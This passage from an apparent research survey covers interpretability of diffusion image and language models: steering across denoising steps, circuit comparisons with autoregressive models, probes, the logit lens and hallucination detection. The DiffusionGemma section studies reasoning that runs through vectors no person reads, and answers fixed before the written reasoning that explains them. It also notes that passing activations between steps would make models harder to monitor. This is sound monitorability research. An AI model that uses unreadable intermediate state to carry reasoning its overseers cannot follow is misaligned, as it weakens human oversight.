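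However, the stages were not tested under the same conditions. The strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage. Middle-stage edits already distorted the picture, so a higher strength would probably not have helped, though that remains possible. The style test favoured the middle stage, because Tinaz and colleagues picked the three features by inspecting images at the middle step and found counterparts for the other steps automatically, by comparing word vectors. The success criterion is also lenient, because a change unrelated to the concept would raise the similarity about half of the time. The size of the rise is more informative, and it was three times as large in the middle stage as in the others.

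Other work supports the rough order. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) measured how long the directions for a concept stay active in cross-attention. Nudity faded first, then objects such as churches, and styles such as Picasso's lasted longest. *SharedSAE* found that suppressing an object's features in SDXL often left its outline in place, so a horse might become a person of roughly the same shape. The prompt-switching test in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* doesn't need an SAE, so it is a useful check on results that depend on how well an SAE fits.

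### Guidance helps only in the middle

Classifier-free guidance provides evidence from outside interpretability, because it also pushes generation in a chosen direction. It was usually applied with the same weight at every step. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) showed in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* that guidance is harmful at the noisiest steps, helpful in the middle and largely unnecessary at the end. They therefore applied it only within an interval of noise levels.

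On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, limiting guidance to an interval of denoising steps lowered the FID of EDM2-XXL, then the best model on that benchmark, from 1.81 to 1.40, with guidance at 6 of 32 steps. For the largest diffusion transformer of Peebles and Xie, the FID fell from 3.04 to 2.40, with guidance at 75 of 250 steps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues searched for the interval with the best score, so some of the gain may come from tuning. But on a smaller model, the best interval stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of steps.

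The guidance interval for SDXL was chosen by eye. Strong guidance at the noisiest steps gave the images for a prompt a few similar compositions and oversaturated their colours. Restricting guidance to half of the steps preserved more variety and made generation over 20 per cent faster.

In one of their side experiments, turning guidance on or off at a single step consistently underestimated the harm, apparently because it builds up over consecutive steps. A steering vector that looks harmless at one step may likewise do damage when applied over twenty.

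Later work has refined this result. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that strong guidance reduces variety in overall composition when applied early and in fine detail when applied late, and it proposes a schedule that peaks in the middle. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had tried smoother schedules and found no gain over switching guidance on and off. *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) builds the interval into training, with no guidance over the noisiest 30 per cent of the time range. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) learned the schedule, then tested guidance in one noise range at a time. Guidance changed the layout most at high noise, moved the content towards the prompt at middle levels, and changed local detail at low noise. This is close to the order that Tinaz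 and colleagues found, although the models and the kind of intervention differ.

Some steering methods already choose which denoising steps to act on based on when content is fixed. Concept sliders skip the first steps to preserve the layout, while Attend-and-Excite acts only in the first half because it has to make a missing object appear.

### One direction or many

Researchers deal with the changing activations in several ways:

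| Approach | What the researcher fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One direction for all steps | One vector per layer | Fails if the right direction changes with the noise level |
| One direction per step | One vector per layer and step | Depends on the steps of a particular sampler |
| One dictionary per step | 50 dictionaries per layer for a 50-step sampler | Features at different steps have no fixed correspondence |
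| One dictionary for all steps | One dictionary | May spend features on differences in noise level |
| One dictionary with the step as an input | One dictionary and a small added network | Needs training data from many steps |
| One dictionary for whole trajectories | One dictionary with a very long input | Can't encode an image until the last step |

Using a single direction for all denoising steps takes the least storage and often works well enough. Offsets in h-space worked after averaging over steps, and SAE features from one-step models kept their effects in multi-step models. *SHIFT* (2026) steers Flux-type transformers with a difference of means computed at the first step and reused at every later step, which worked as well as a separate difference for each step. It stores a vector for every text token, so a separate set per step would multiply the storage by the number of steps.

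*Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for reusing one vector: these models follow a straight path from noise to image. This is weaker support than the comparison in *SHIFT*. Training on straight paths doesn't guarantee that the model follows one, and even if it did, adaptive normalisation would still change the activations with the noise level.

Even a direction that stays the same may need a different strength at each step. *D-Scope* (2026) therefore scales a unit-length direction u to the typical length R(t) of the activations at that step:

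h′ = h + ρ · R(t) · u

The added vector is then the same fraction ρ of the typical activation length at every step.

At the other extreme, *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) fits a linear probe at every layer and step and uses each probe's direction as a steering vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) suggests that so many vectors are rarely needed. It adds steering vectors to the outputs of the blocks to approximate the effect of reinforcement learning, which fine-tunes a model to score well on a reward. Two sets of vectors, one for early steps and one for late steps, kept 83 to 94 per cent as much energy (the squared size of the change) as eight sets. The vectors also worked with samplers that used a different number of steps.

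### Dictionaries that take time into account

Training a dictionary takes far more compute than training a direction. Each of Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs took between 20 minutes and an hour to train on one graphics card, so covering all 50 steps would take about 17 to 50 hours per block. The 50 dictionaries would have about 13 million parameters each, or about 655 million in total. Feature numbers also don't correspond between dictionaries, so Tinaz and colleagues had to match their style features across steps by word vector.

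Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, instead trained one SAE for all steps and gave it the step as an input. They worked with PixArt, a text-to-image diffusion transformer, and trained an SAE for each of its 28 layers. Before an activation x enters the encoder, they rescale it:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift

The scale and shift depend on the noise level and start training at the values from the model's own adaptive normalisation. If the same content produces a value of 2 at one step and 8 at another, a scale of −0.75 at the second step reduces the 8 to 2, so the encoder receives 2 both times.

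The time input improved reconstruction only slightly over an ordinary SAE. On validation data, the mean squared error fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction rose from 0.935 to 0.944. Training the ordinary SAE on a random sixteenth of each image's tokens helped more, raising the similarity to 0.962. Huang and colleagues also report a sparsity of 5 per cent. If that is a share of their dictionary's 73,728 features, about 3,700 are active per token, compared with 10 to 160 in the SDXL Turbo dictionaries, and individual features would be harder to interpret. They show their edits, such as ageing a boy or removing Rococo ornament from a house, as example pictures.

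The denoising step was a more important input in *DifFRACT* (2026), which trains transcoders, a variant of the SAE that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Without the step, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. *SharedSAE* uses 28.1 million parameters to cover four U-Net blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. Removing its time input made the features it picked out for a concept only slightly less consistent, with overlap falling from 0.735 to 0.720. The features that represent a concept still changed during denoising. In one block, the overlap between a concept's five strongest features and the five strongest at the start fell from 0.746 to 0.485, so a list of features chosen at the first step is partly out of date by the end.

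*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) compares denoising steps most directly. Its method, ReSAE, records the activation at one image position of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six steps and fits a linear formula that predicts each activation from the one before. This formula alone explains 67 per cent of the variance at the later steps. ReSAE then trains one sparse autoencoder on the first activation and the five prediction errors, so its features describe what changes at each step.

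One experiment tested whether a dictionary's features show when something changed. The prompt was switched at one of four known steps, for example from a cat to a tiger, and a linear classifier had to identify the step from the resulting change in the features. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

| Dictionary | Correct step, all features | Correct step, five features | Variance of activations explained |
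|---|---|---|---|
| One per step, trained on prediction errors | 63% | 42% | 44% |
| One for all steps | 35% | 32% | 53% |
| One for whole trajectories, trained on raw activations | 31% | 33% | 58% |
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 47% |

Single-step dictionaries have a built-in advantage here, since each feature belongs to a known step. ReSAE nearly matches them with five features and can also follow one feature through time. The dictionary that reconstructed the activations best did worst when the classifier could use all features, so reconstruction error alone is a poor basis for choosing a dictionary. On a diffusion transformer, a classifier choosing between three steps picked the right one 62 per cent of the time from five ReSAE features, against 54 per cent for a TIDE-type SAE. The two were level once Yeung and colleagues removed the overall size of the change, from which much about the timing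 can be inferred.

The test favors the property ReSAE was designed to have. When Yeung and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the dictionaries, ReSAE had the largest effect for a given amount of distortion, but most differences between designs were within the margin of error.

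## Do diffusion language models compute in the same way as autoregressive ones?

Diffusion language models have a vocabulary and an ordinary transformer's residual stream, so tools built for autoregressive models should suit them better than they suit Flux. But a circuit found in an autoregressive model only carries over if the diffusion model computes its answers in a similar way. The evidence suggests that it sometimes does, depending on the task and how the model was built.

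### Where the models come from

LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, was trained from scratch to fill in masked text. Training from scratch this way takes a lot of compute because masked training converges slowly. Most developers therefore start from a trained autoregressive model, let every position attend to all the others, and continue training on partly masked text (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026, *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*).

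| Diffusion model | Origin | Natural comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Trained from scratch | LLaMA-3-8B, similar in architecture and size |
| Dream-7B | Converted | Qwen2.5-7B, its starting point |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | Converted | LLaMA-2-7B, its starting point |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | Converted | Ling-mini-2.0, its starting point |
| DiffusionGemma | Converted | Gemma 4 26B A4B, its starting point |

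Google released DiffusionGemma as an open model in June 2026. It has 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time, and writes blocks of 256 tokens. Its developers, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), report in *DiffusionGemma* that it generates text up to four times as fast as an autoregressive model on a dedicated graphics card, but that its output is worse than that of the standard Gemma 4. They recommend it for interactive work on a single machine. A cloud service with many users can already keep its hardware busy with an autoregressive model, so it gains little speed from diffusion.

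Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes how DiffusionGemma starts from 256 random words from the vocabulary and has to work out which of them are noise. It can also replace a word that no longer fits, which standard masked diffusion can't do. Because DiffusionGemma doesn't use masks, findings about mask tokens may not apply to it.

### The order in which the models fill in text

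In principle, a masked diffusion model can fill in positions in any order. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) traces LLaDA and Dream as they answer a question about the Teton Range and Jackson Hole in 1,024 steps. LLaDA mostly goes from left to right, with small reversals of one or two tokens, while Dream jumps around. After 16 steps, LLaDA had written the beginning of its first sentence in order. Dream had also written a beginning, but had placed the word "Park" further along, with masks in between. These are example traces, and the paper gives no statistic for the order over many texts.

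They trace the difference partly to the samplers. LLaDA's sampler keeps the tokens with the highest probability, which usually come right after the existing text. Dream's sampler first fills positions with low entropy, where the probabilities are least spread out. Suppose that at one position two tokens have a probability of 50 per cent each, and at a second position, one token has 55 per cent and 45 others have 1 per cent each. LLaDA's sampler would fill the second position, because 55 is more than 50. Dream's would fill the first, because its entropy is 0.69 nats, compared with 2.40 for the second. Decoding order thus depends on both the model and its sampler.

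The order seems to affect whether extra steps help. On long factual answers, LLaDA's score stayed at about 0.27 whether it used 128 or 1,024 steps, while Dream's score rose with each increase in steps. Guo and Tan attribute the difference to LLaDA's nearly sequential order, though the two models also differ in training data and origin.

Text further to the right can also mislead a diffusion model. Guo and Tan had people sort 200 hallucinated outputs by type of failure, and found sudden switches to an unrelated topic, such as a geometry lesson after a question about mushrooms, in 58 per cent of Dream's and 38 per cent of LLaDA's. They attribute these switches to the model filling in a stray number or code keyword at a later position, then writing text that leads up to it. An autoregressive model can't fail in this way. Nobody has tested the explanation by removing the stray token.

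### What conversion changes inside the model

Kong and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. Each pair has the same architecture and began with the same weights, so differences come from the conversion. They used four tasks:

- Indirect object identification: complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- Greater-than: given that a film came out in 1975, name a later year in which it became popular.
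- Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 4, 6 and 8 to make 24, as 6 × (8 − 4).
- Semantic infilling: fill the gap in "The chef chopped the … and added them to the boiling soup."

In the first two tasks, the text to the left is enough to find the answer. In Countdown and infilling, the model also has to satisfy constraints from the rest of the sequence.

To find the computation behind an answer, Kong and colleagues paired every prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer, such as a Countdown target that is one higher. They then used gradient-based attribution to estimate the effect of each connection between two components. For the diffusion models, both versions had the same masks, so the estimates reflect the change in the prompt. They kept the 1,000 connections, or edges, with the largest estimates in each model and compared the two sets:

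overlap = edges in both sets / edges in either set

An overlap of 0.008 means that the two sets share only about 16 of their 1,000 edges. They also computed the average depth of the computation, or its centre of attribution:

centre = Σ l · A_l / Σ A_l

A_l is the total attribution in layer l. If layer 2 has an attribution of 3 and layer 10 has 1, the centre is (2 × 3 + 10 × 1) / (3 + 1) = 4.

| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Centre, autoregressive | Centre, diffusion |
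|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen / Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen / Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen / Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen / Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
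| Infilling | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

The shift in depth follows the same division between tasks. On Countdown, the centre moved about twelve layers earlier in both pairs, while on indirect object identification it moved slightly later. This pattern held when Kong and colleagues resampled the prompts and when they kept from 50 to 1,000 edges.

Kong and colleagues conclude that converting an autoregressive model into a diffusion model preserves inherited pathways where they still suit the task. Their best evidence is an ablation on indirect object identification. Removing the edges that the original and converted models share lowered accuracy to 28.1 per cent, while removing equally many edges that they don't share left it at 92.4 per cent. The overlap in edges fits the conclusion less well. Qwen and Dream share more edges on infilling than on indirect object identification,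 and LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA share few edges on any task.

For infilling, the size of the shift is uncertain. Dream's centre was 3.8 in the main experiment, which used three denoising steps, but 10.6 and 10.7 in a separate test with two and four steps. Kong and colleagues don't explain the gap. Dream's centre was earlier than Qwen's in both experiments, by ten layers in the main one and three in the separate test.

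On Countdown they also switched off the most important components in Dream's layers 2 to 8. Accuracy fell from 91.2 to 35.2 per cent, whereas switching off random dimensions or later components left it at 89.4 per cent. The starting value is puzzling, because Dream solved only 47.7 per cent of the full Countdown set. The result shows that these early components matter to Dream, but not that they matter more than in Qwen, because the same ablation on Qwen is missing and damage to early layers usually disturbs all the later ones.

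### What equal-size graphs can show

Keeping 1,000 edges in each model makes the comparison fairer, since a larger graph would overlap more with any other graph by chance. But the same number of edges can cover very different shares of the computation. If, hypothetically, the top 1,000 edges held 80 per cent of the attribution in Qwen and 40 per cent in Dream, we would be comparing most of Qwen's circuit with less than half of Dream's. Kong and colleagues find that computation is more spread out in the converted models, and they describe their graphs as summaries of the strongest connections, not complete circuits.

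The exact edges also depend on how the prompts are corrupted. When Kong and colleagues corrupted the indirect-object prompts by swapping in the other name from the same sentence, the overlap between Qwen and Dream doubled from 0.193 to 0.390. The depth of the centres hardly changed, at 16.2 for Qwen and 19.1 for Dream, so the depth result is more robust than the overlap result.

All the graphs come from prompts that both models in a pair solved, which was only about a fifth of the Countdown set. They don't cover the models' failures or the problems that Dream solves and Qwen doesn't. The comparison also can't separate the effects of masked training from those of the new training data, because conversion changes both.

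Kong and colleagues then applied the logit lens to single components. In Qwen, important attention heads on the indirect-object task pointed clearly to names such as "Dan" or "Ben". Two of Dream's important components pointed to "Browser" and "Kremlin", while DiffuLLaMA kept heads that pointed to names. On the greater-than task, a measure of how far a component's top token stands out was 3.1 in Qwen and 0.09 in Dream. If several components share work that one head used to do, ablating them one at a time will miss much of it. More than 70 per cent of the important components stayed the same from one denoising step to the next, which helps circuit analysis.

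Diffusion and autoregressive models may also differ in how much each layer changes its input. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) proposes skipping layers whose activations closely resemble those of a neighboring layer, on the hypothesis that this degrades diffusion models only slightly and autoregressive models more. The method skips the same layers for every task, but given the results on depth, late layers that matter little on Countdown may still matter for picking out a name. Similar activations are also weak evidence that a layer is redundant, because a small change in the right direction can alter the output.

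### Induction from both sides

Converted models start with circuits from an autoregressive model, so studying them can't show what masked training produces by itself. For *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small autoregressive and masked diffusion models from scratch on the same data. Both kinds had the same architecture, with one to three attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

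They looked for induction, one of the best-understood abilities of language models. If a text contains "W X A Y R" and later "W X", a model with induction predicts A. Autoregressive models do this with a pair of attention heads. The first records at each position which token came before it, and the second finds the earlier position preceded by X and copies its token, A.

A masked diffusion model faces a different problem. It has to fill the gap in "W X ? Y R", and every mask looks the same, so the mask itself gives no clue about what to search for. The diffusion models learned this circuit:

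1. In the first layer, one head writes the token to the left of each position into the residual stream, and another head writes the token to the right.
2. The masked position now holds the information "X on the left, Y on the right", and so does the position of A in the other copy.
3. In the second layer, induction heads match the two and attend from the mask to A. Some match on the left neighbour and others on the right.
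4. These heads copy A, which raises its score at the masked position.

Catruna and Radoi tested the models on sequences of 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so that only copying could help. The induction score is how much the repeat raises the log probability of the right token. Models with one layer scored about zero. With two layers, the diffusion model scored 4.13 nats when copying from the earlier half and 4.07 when copying from the later half. A gain of 4.13 nats makes the right token about 60 times as likely. The autoregressive model can't copy from the later half at all.

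The advantage comes from seeing both neighbours of the gap:

| Visible next to the gap | Two-layer model | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Left side only | Autoregressive | 3.46 |
| Left side only | Diffusion | 2.23 |
| Both sides | Diffusion | 4.39 |

When given only the preceding tokens, as an autoregressive model is, the diffusion model was clearly worse at induction. Its score with context on both sides was close to the sum of its two one-sided scores.

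Several interventions support the proposed circuit. In the two-layer models, switching off the main left-neighbour head reduced performance by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and switching off the main right-neighbour head reduced it by 1.6 to 2.1, out of totals between 3.5 and 3.9. Catruna and Radoi also tested prompts where the left and right neighbours pointed to different answers. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and removing either head made them favour the answer that the other head supported. All six models they analysed had the same organisation, although the individual heads differed.

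This is stronger causal evidence than the graphs of the converted models provide, but it comes from much smaller models. The text is random, and Catruna and Radoi removed the models' normalisation layers to analyse the circuit. Nobody has yet shown that LLaDA or Dream uses the same circuit on ordinary language.

### A hidden clock

Image diffusion models receive the noise level as an input. Catruna and Radoi's language models did not, but they computed an equivalent, the fraction of the sequence that was masked. A linear probe reading a single position could not predict this fraction from the input embeddings. After the first attention layer, a probe on the residual stream explained 82 to 91 per cent of the variation in it, at both masked and visible positions. An attention head could compute the fraction by attending evenly to all tokens.

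The models also use the fraction of masked tokens when making predictions. When Catruna and Radoi kept the words around a gap fixed and masked more tokens far away, the model became less certain about the gap, and its entropy rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. They then took the activation's component along the probe's direction from a heavily masked text and inserted it into a lightly masked one. This reproduced 40 per cent of the rise on average, with a range from 13 to 88 per cent, while a change of the same size in a random direction had little effect. The effect may be only partial because later layers can recompute the true fraction from other positions.

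Induction hardly depends on this clock. With the two nearest tokens on each side visible, its score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as masking reached 90 per cent. But a steering vector or probe direction that overlaps with the clock direction could change the model's confidence as well as what it writes. A clock would have to work differently in DiffusionGemma, which has no mask tokens to count.

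### How DiffusionGemma arrives at an answer

Interpretability research on DiffusionGemma began within weeks of its release. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examines whether DiffusionGemma's reasoning is harder to follow than Gemma's. Between steps, the model passes on its current text and one vector per position. Each vector is an average of word embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4 at some position, the vector mixes their embeddings in those proportions. The model can therefore pursue several possibilities that don't appear in the text.

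Engels and colleagues measured the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. This chain is up to 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4 if the vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if they count as readable. They could limit the vectors to words with a probability above 0.03 without lowering benchmark scores, and most of these words were guesses at the final text or close to it. These results support the lower figure, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove it.

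They also found cases in which DiffusionGemma works in an order that no autoregressive model could:

- Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after a single step that everything beyond about position 55 would be empty. The finished answer had 50 tokens.
- Asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, answer first, it had settled on 9 by the fourth step. Three steps later, after filling in the reasoning, it corrected this to 8. (Counting 400 itself gives 9.)
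- Asked to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" for a final digit 3, it sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the next terms, and only then replaced it. The finished text doesn't contain this step.

These are single examples, and how often such behaviour occurs is unknown. The model also sometimes produces a wrong answer early and does not correct it.

*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up on the Alignment Forum, found signs of the model's autoregressive origin. The order in which it commits to positions follows the logic of the task but leans towards left to right. Its activations become less similar to Gemma's in deeper layers, but probes and steering directions fitted on Gemma largely work on it.

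The follow-up also measured when the answer stops changing and whether replacing parts of the written reasoning with random tokens alters it. On harder problems, the answer tended to settle late and to depend on the reasoning. On easier ones, the answer often settled before the reasoning had been written and changed less when tokens were replaced, so the reasoning may have played little part in producing those early answers.

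## What can be read from a half-denoised text?

Halfway through denoising, the text of a masked diffusion language model consists of some words and many identical mask tokens. The activations at the masks differ because they depend on the surrounding words, and they already contain part of what the model will write. The logit lens, linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can all read these activations to some degree, although several of the reported numbers depend as much on the reading method as on the model.

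### The logit lens over layers and steps

In an autoregressive model, the logit lens follows one prediction through the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model that receives "A B C A B". The token C may enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reach first place at the last layer. In a diffusion model, every position has new activations at each denoising step, so the lens produces a surface over layers and steps. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, computed this surface as follows:

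1. Generate a text and save the activation h at every position, layer and step.
2. Multiply h by the model's output matrix and take the highest-scoring token.
3. Compute the agreement, which is the share of positions where this token matches the finished text.

Agreement measures how early the model's final choice becomes readable. It doesn't measure whether the choice is right.

The tests covered Dream, LLaDA and two small models, MDLM and SEDD, which each have 124 million parameters and 12 blocks. The small models share an architecture and training data but use different training losses. The table gives MDLM's agreement in per cent over 128 denoising steps.

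| Denoising step | First block | Sixth block | Ninth block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Middle | 11.3 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 60.1 |
| Last | 20.9 | 54.9 | 77.4 | 86.9 |

The predictions of MDLM and SEDD form gradually along both axes. In Dream and LLaDA, the final words become readable abruptly, at layers 22 and 26 respectively. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, but they compared only two small and two large models, and the two groups also differ in architecture, training data and how they receive the noise level.

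Their summary lists only the layers from 22 or 26 onwards as contributing to the large models' predictions, which doesn't follow from the lens results. In Kong and colleagues' Countdown experiment, the important computation in Dream was centred near layer 5. Zhou and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews with half of the tokens masked. Accuracy reached 95.0 per cent at layer 8 of Dream and 95.5 per cent at layer 14 of LLaDA. The earlier layers therefore contain much readable information, but not in the format that the output layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this the main weakness of the lens, and adds that the lens shows correlation, not causation.

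The format problem is worst in MDLM. Agreement never exceeded about 8 per cent with the output matrix alone, but it reached 87 per cent when Zhou and colleagues applied the complete output layer, including its adaptive normalisation, which takes the noise level as an input. They conclude that MDLM's activations are essentially unreadable without the noise level. However, using the output matrix alone leaves out both the normalisation and the noise level, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Running the complete output layer with a wrong noise level would. SEDD also uses adaptive normalisation, and the output matrix alone reached 72 per cent on it.

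Masked positions are more interesting than visible ones, since a visible word is easy to repeat. At MDLM's last block, agreement at still-masked positions rose from 3.6 per cent at the first step to 53.1 per cent at the last. Dream's agreement on visible words unexpectedly fell from 97.6 per cent at step 32 of 64 to 66.4 per cent at the final step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model does not handle texts with very few masks well. Another possible reason is that the training loss scores only masked positions, so training does not force the model to reproduce a word that is already there.

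### How much changes from layer to layer and step to step

In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked whether LLaDA's layers gradually improve one guess or do unrelated jobs. They ran an instruction-tuned LLaDA on ten school mathematics problems, with 128 tokens and 64 steps. The activations of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, which suggests that the layers make small corrections. The lens, applied with the model's own final normalisation, again recovered few of the final words from early layers and many from late ones, at both masked and visible positions.

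They then removed blocks, letting the activations pass through unchanged:

| Blocks removed | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One (average over positions) | 60.9% |
| Two in a row (average) | 48.8% |
| Four in a row (average) | 28.8% |
| Blocks 1–4 | 0% |
| Blocks 15–18 | 30% |
| Blocks 29–32 | 10% |

Each problem is worth ten points, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that the layers matter even though their activations look alike. The first attention layer was especially hard to replace, perhaps because it is where information first passes between words.

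The last layer's activations had a similarity of about 0.96 to 0.99 from one denoising step to the next. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model carries a stable state which standard sampling discards. A simpler explanation is that each step in this set-up fills only two of the 128 positions, so most of the input stays the same.

Zhong and colleagues got better evidence by reusing activations between steps. They added a small attention module to the first block that gives each step the previous step's last-layer activations, and trained it on 1,000 reasoning problems. On the mathematics test GSM8K, with 256 tokens, the instruction-tuned LLaDA rose from 78.6 to 80.1 per cent when they trained only the new module, and to 83.5 per cent when they also fine-tuned the original weights. On Countdown, with 128 tokens, training the module alone gave no gain (23.1 against 23.4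 per cent), while training both reached 38.3 per cent. The previous activations thus seem to contain something useful that isn't in the text, but much of the improvement depends on the extra fine-tuning. A model built this way would also be harder to monitor, because it would pass activations between steps as well as the partly written text.

### What a linear probe recovers over time

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) followed single words through denoising. The study used the base version of LLaDA on Wikipedia passages of 10 to 25 tokens, with 40 per cent of the tokens masked and 32 denoising steps. Lu recorded the last layer's activations at the masked positions and trained linear probes on 1,000 passages to predict three properties of the original word. Tests on 200 other passages, repeated with three random seeds, gave these accuracies:

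| Property of the hidden word | Number of classes | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | A few groups | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Broad type (such as name, number, punctuation) | 6 | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| The exact word | About 3,400 | 13.4% | 15.5% |

It may seem odd that the probes hardly improve while the model fills in the text. The rise for part of speech, 2.3 points, is smaller than the variation between seeds, which was 3 to 4 points. The set-up leaves little room for more:

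- About 60 per cent of each short passage is visible from the start. Later steps add only the model's own guesses, which contain no new information about the original words.
- Predictions settle early. The average number reached its final prediction after 3.4 steps, and the average punctuation mark after 5.0, so most of the 32 steps come after the change.
- Lu read only the last layer, where the model has already turned what it knows into a guess at the word. Earlier layers might change more.

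Separate probes for each step ended at 58.6 per cent for part of speech and 14.6 per cent for the word, so using one probe for all steps isn't the reason.

The low accuracy on exact words reflects the probe more than the model. A third of the test words never occurred in the probe's training data, so it couldn't get them right. On the others it scored 23.4 per cent, and the right word was among its top ten 51.7 per cent of the time. The model's own output layer, which is also linear once the activations are normalised, did far better. When Lu grouped the words by when their predictions settled, the model got at least 30 per cent right in every group. Lu therefore claims only that a probe recovers part of speech more easily than the exact word, not how much more easily. This doesn't show that the model works out grammar first and words later, because both curves are nearly flat.

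### Damage and false confidence

Lu masked 20 per cent of the filled positions again at a given step and let the model continue. Final accuracy fell by about one point when this happened at the first step, and by about 11 points at the worst time, between steps 15 and 18. Almost all of that larger loss, 10.92 of 10.96 points, was at the positions Lu had masked again. At step 2 accuracy fell by only 3.13 points, but 2.96 of those came from positions Lu hadn't touched, presumably because the other words had not yet settled and still depended on the missing ones.

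Lu interprets the peak as a window in which the model is most sensitive to interventions, but the size of the peak is suspicious. If the model gets roughly 45 per cent of the masked words right, masking a fifth of the positions again can lower accuracy by only about 9 points. A loss of 11 points would mean that the model almost never restored these words correctly, although it had more context than when it first chose them. The sampler, which follows a fixed schedule, may have left some of these positions unfilled. Counting the masks in the finished texts would show whether this caused the peak.

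The estimate of 45 per cent comes from Lu's calibration results. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80 per cent of the time when it gives its top word a probability of 80 per cent. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in group) · |accuracy − average confidence|

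In one representative run, this error rose from 0.034 at the first step to 0.415 at the last, with most of the rise occurring by step 16. At the last step, the model's average confidence was 0.877 for the words it had right and 0.819 for those it had wrong, so confidence still distinguished right words from wrong ones, but only slightly.

The likely cause is that a filled word becomes part of the input, so at the next step the model can repeat it with high confidence whether or not it was a good choice. A monitor that uses confidence should therefore record the confidence at the moment the model fills the position.

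### Detecting false answers from the trajectory

Confidence at the end is therefore a poor guide to hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model presents as fact. Hemmat, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *TDGNet*, argue that a detector should use the whole course of denoising, since a diffusion model may correct an error or drift into one along the way. They generate answers of 32 tokens in 16 steps and then proceed as follows:

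1. Save the last layer's activations and attention weights at four points between the first step and the last.
2. At each point, connect two tokens if the attention between them, averaged over heads, exceeds a threshold.
3. Let every token collect information from its neighbours and update a running memory that carries over to the next point.
4. Average over the tokens and train a classifier to predict whether the answer is false.

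The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

| Method | Basis | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning between five answers | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Lexical similarity | Differences in wording between five answers | 0.53 | 0.69 |
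| TSV | Activations | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| CCS | Activations | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| TDGNet | Activations and attention at four steps | 0.68 | 0.73 |

*TDGNet* reports an 8.5 per cent lead over TSV, which it describes as the second-best method on LLaDA, but semantic entropy is closer, only 0.03 behind in the same table. TDGNet's clearer advantage is speed. It needs one generated answer per question instead of five, and took 442 seconds for 100 questions, compared with 2,101 seconds.

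Using several denoising steps adds little over a single well-chosen one. On LLaDA, a similar detector that used the attention graph from only one step averaged 0.61 at the start of denoising, 0.66 in the middle and 0.64 at the end. Using several steps raised the best of these averages by 0.02.

Hemmat and colleagues also removed the connections between tokens, and the scores fell to between 0.40 and 0.49. They take this as proof that single activations are insufficient. But a score of 0.40 is worse than guessing, and CCS did better using activations alone, so the reduced detector may just have trained badly.

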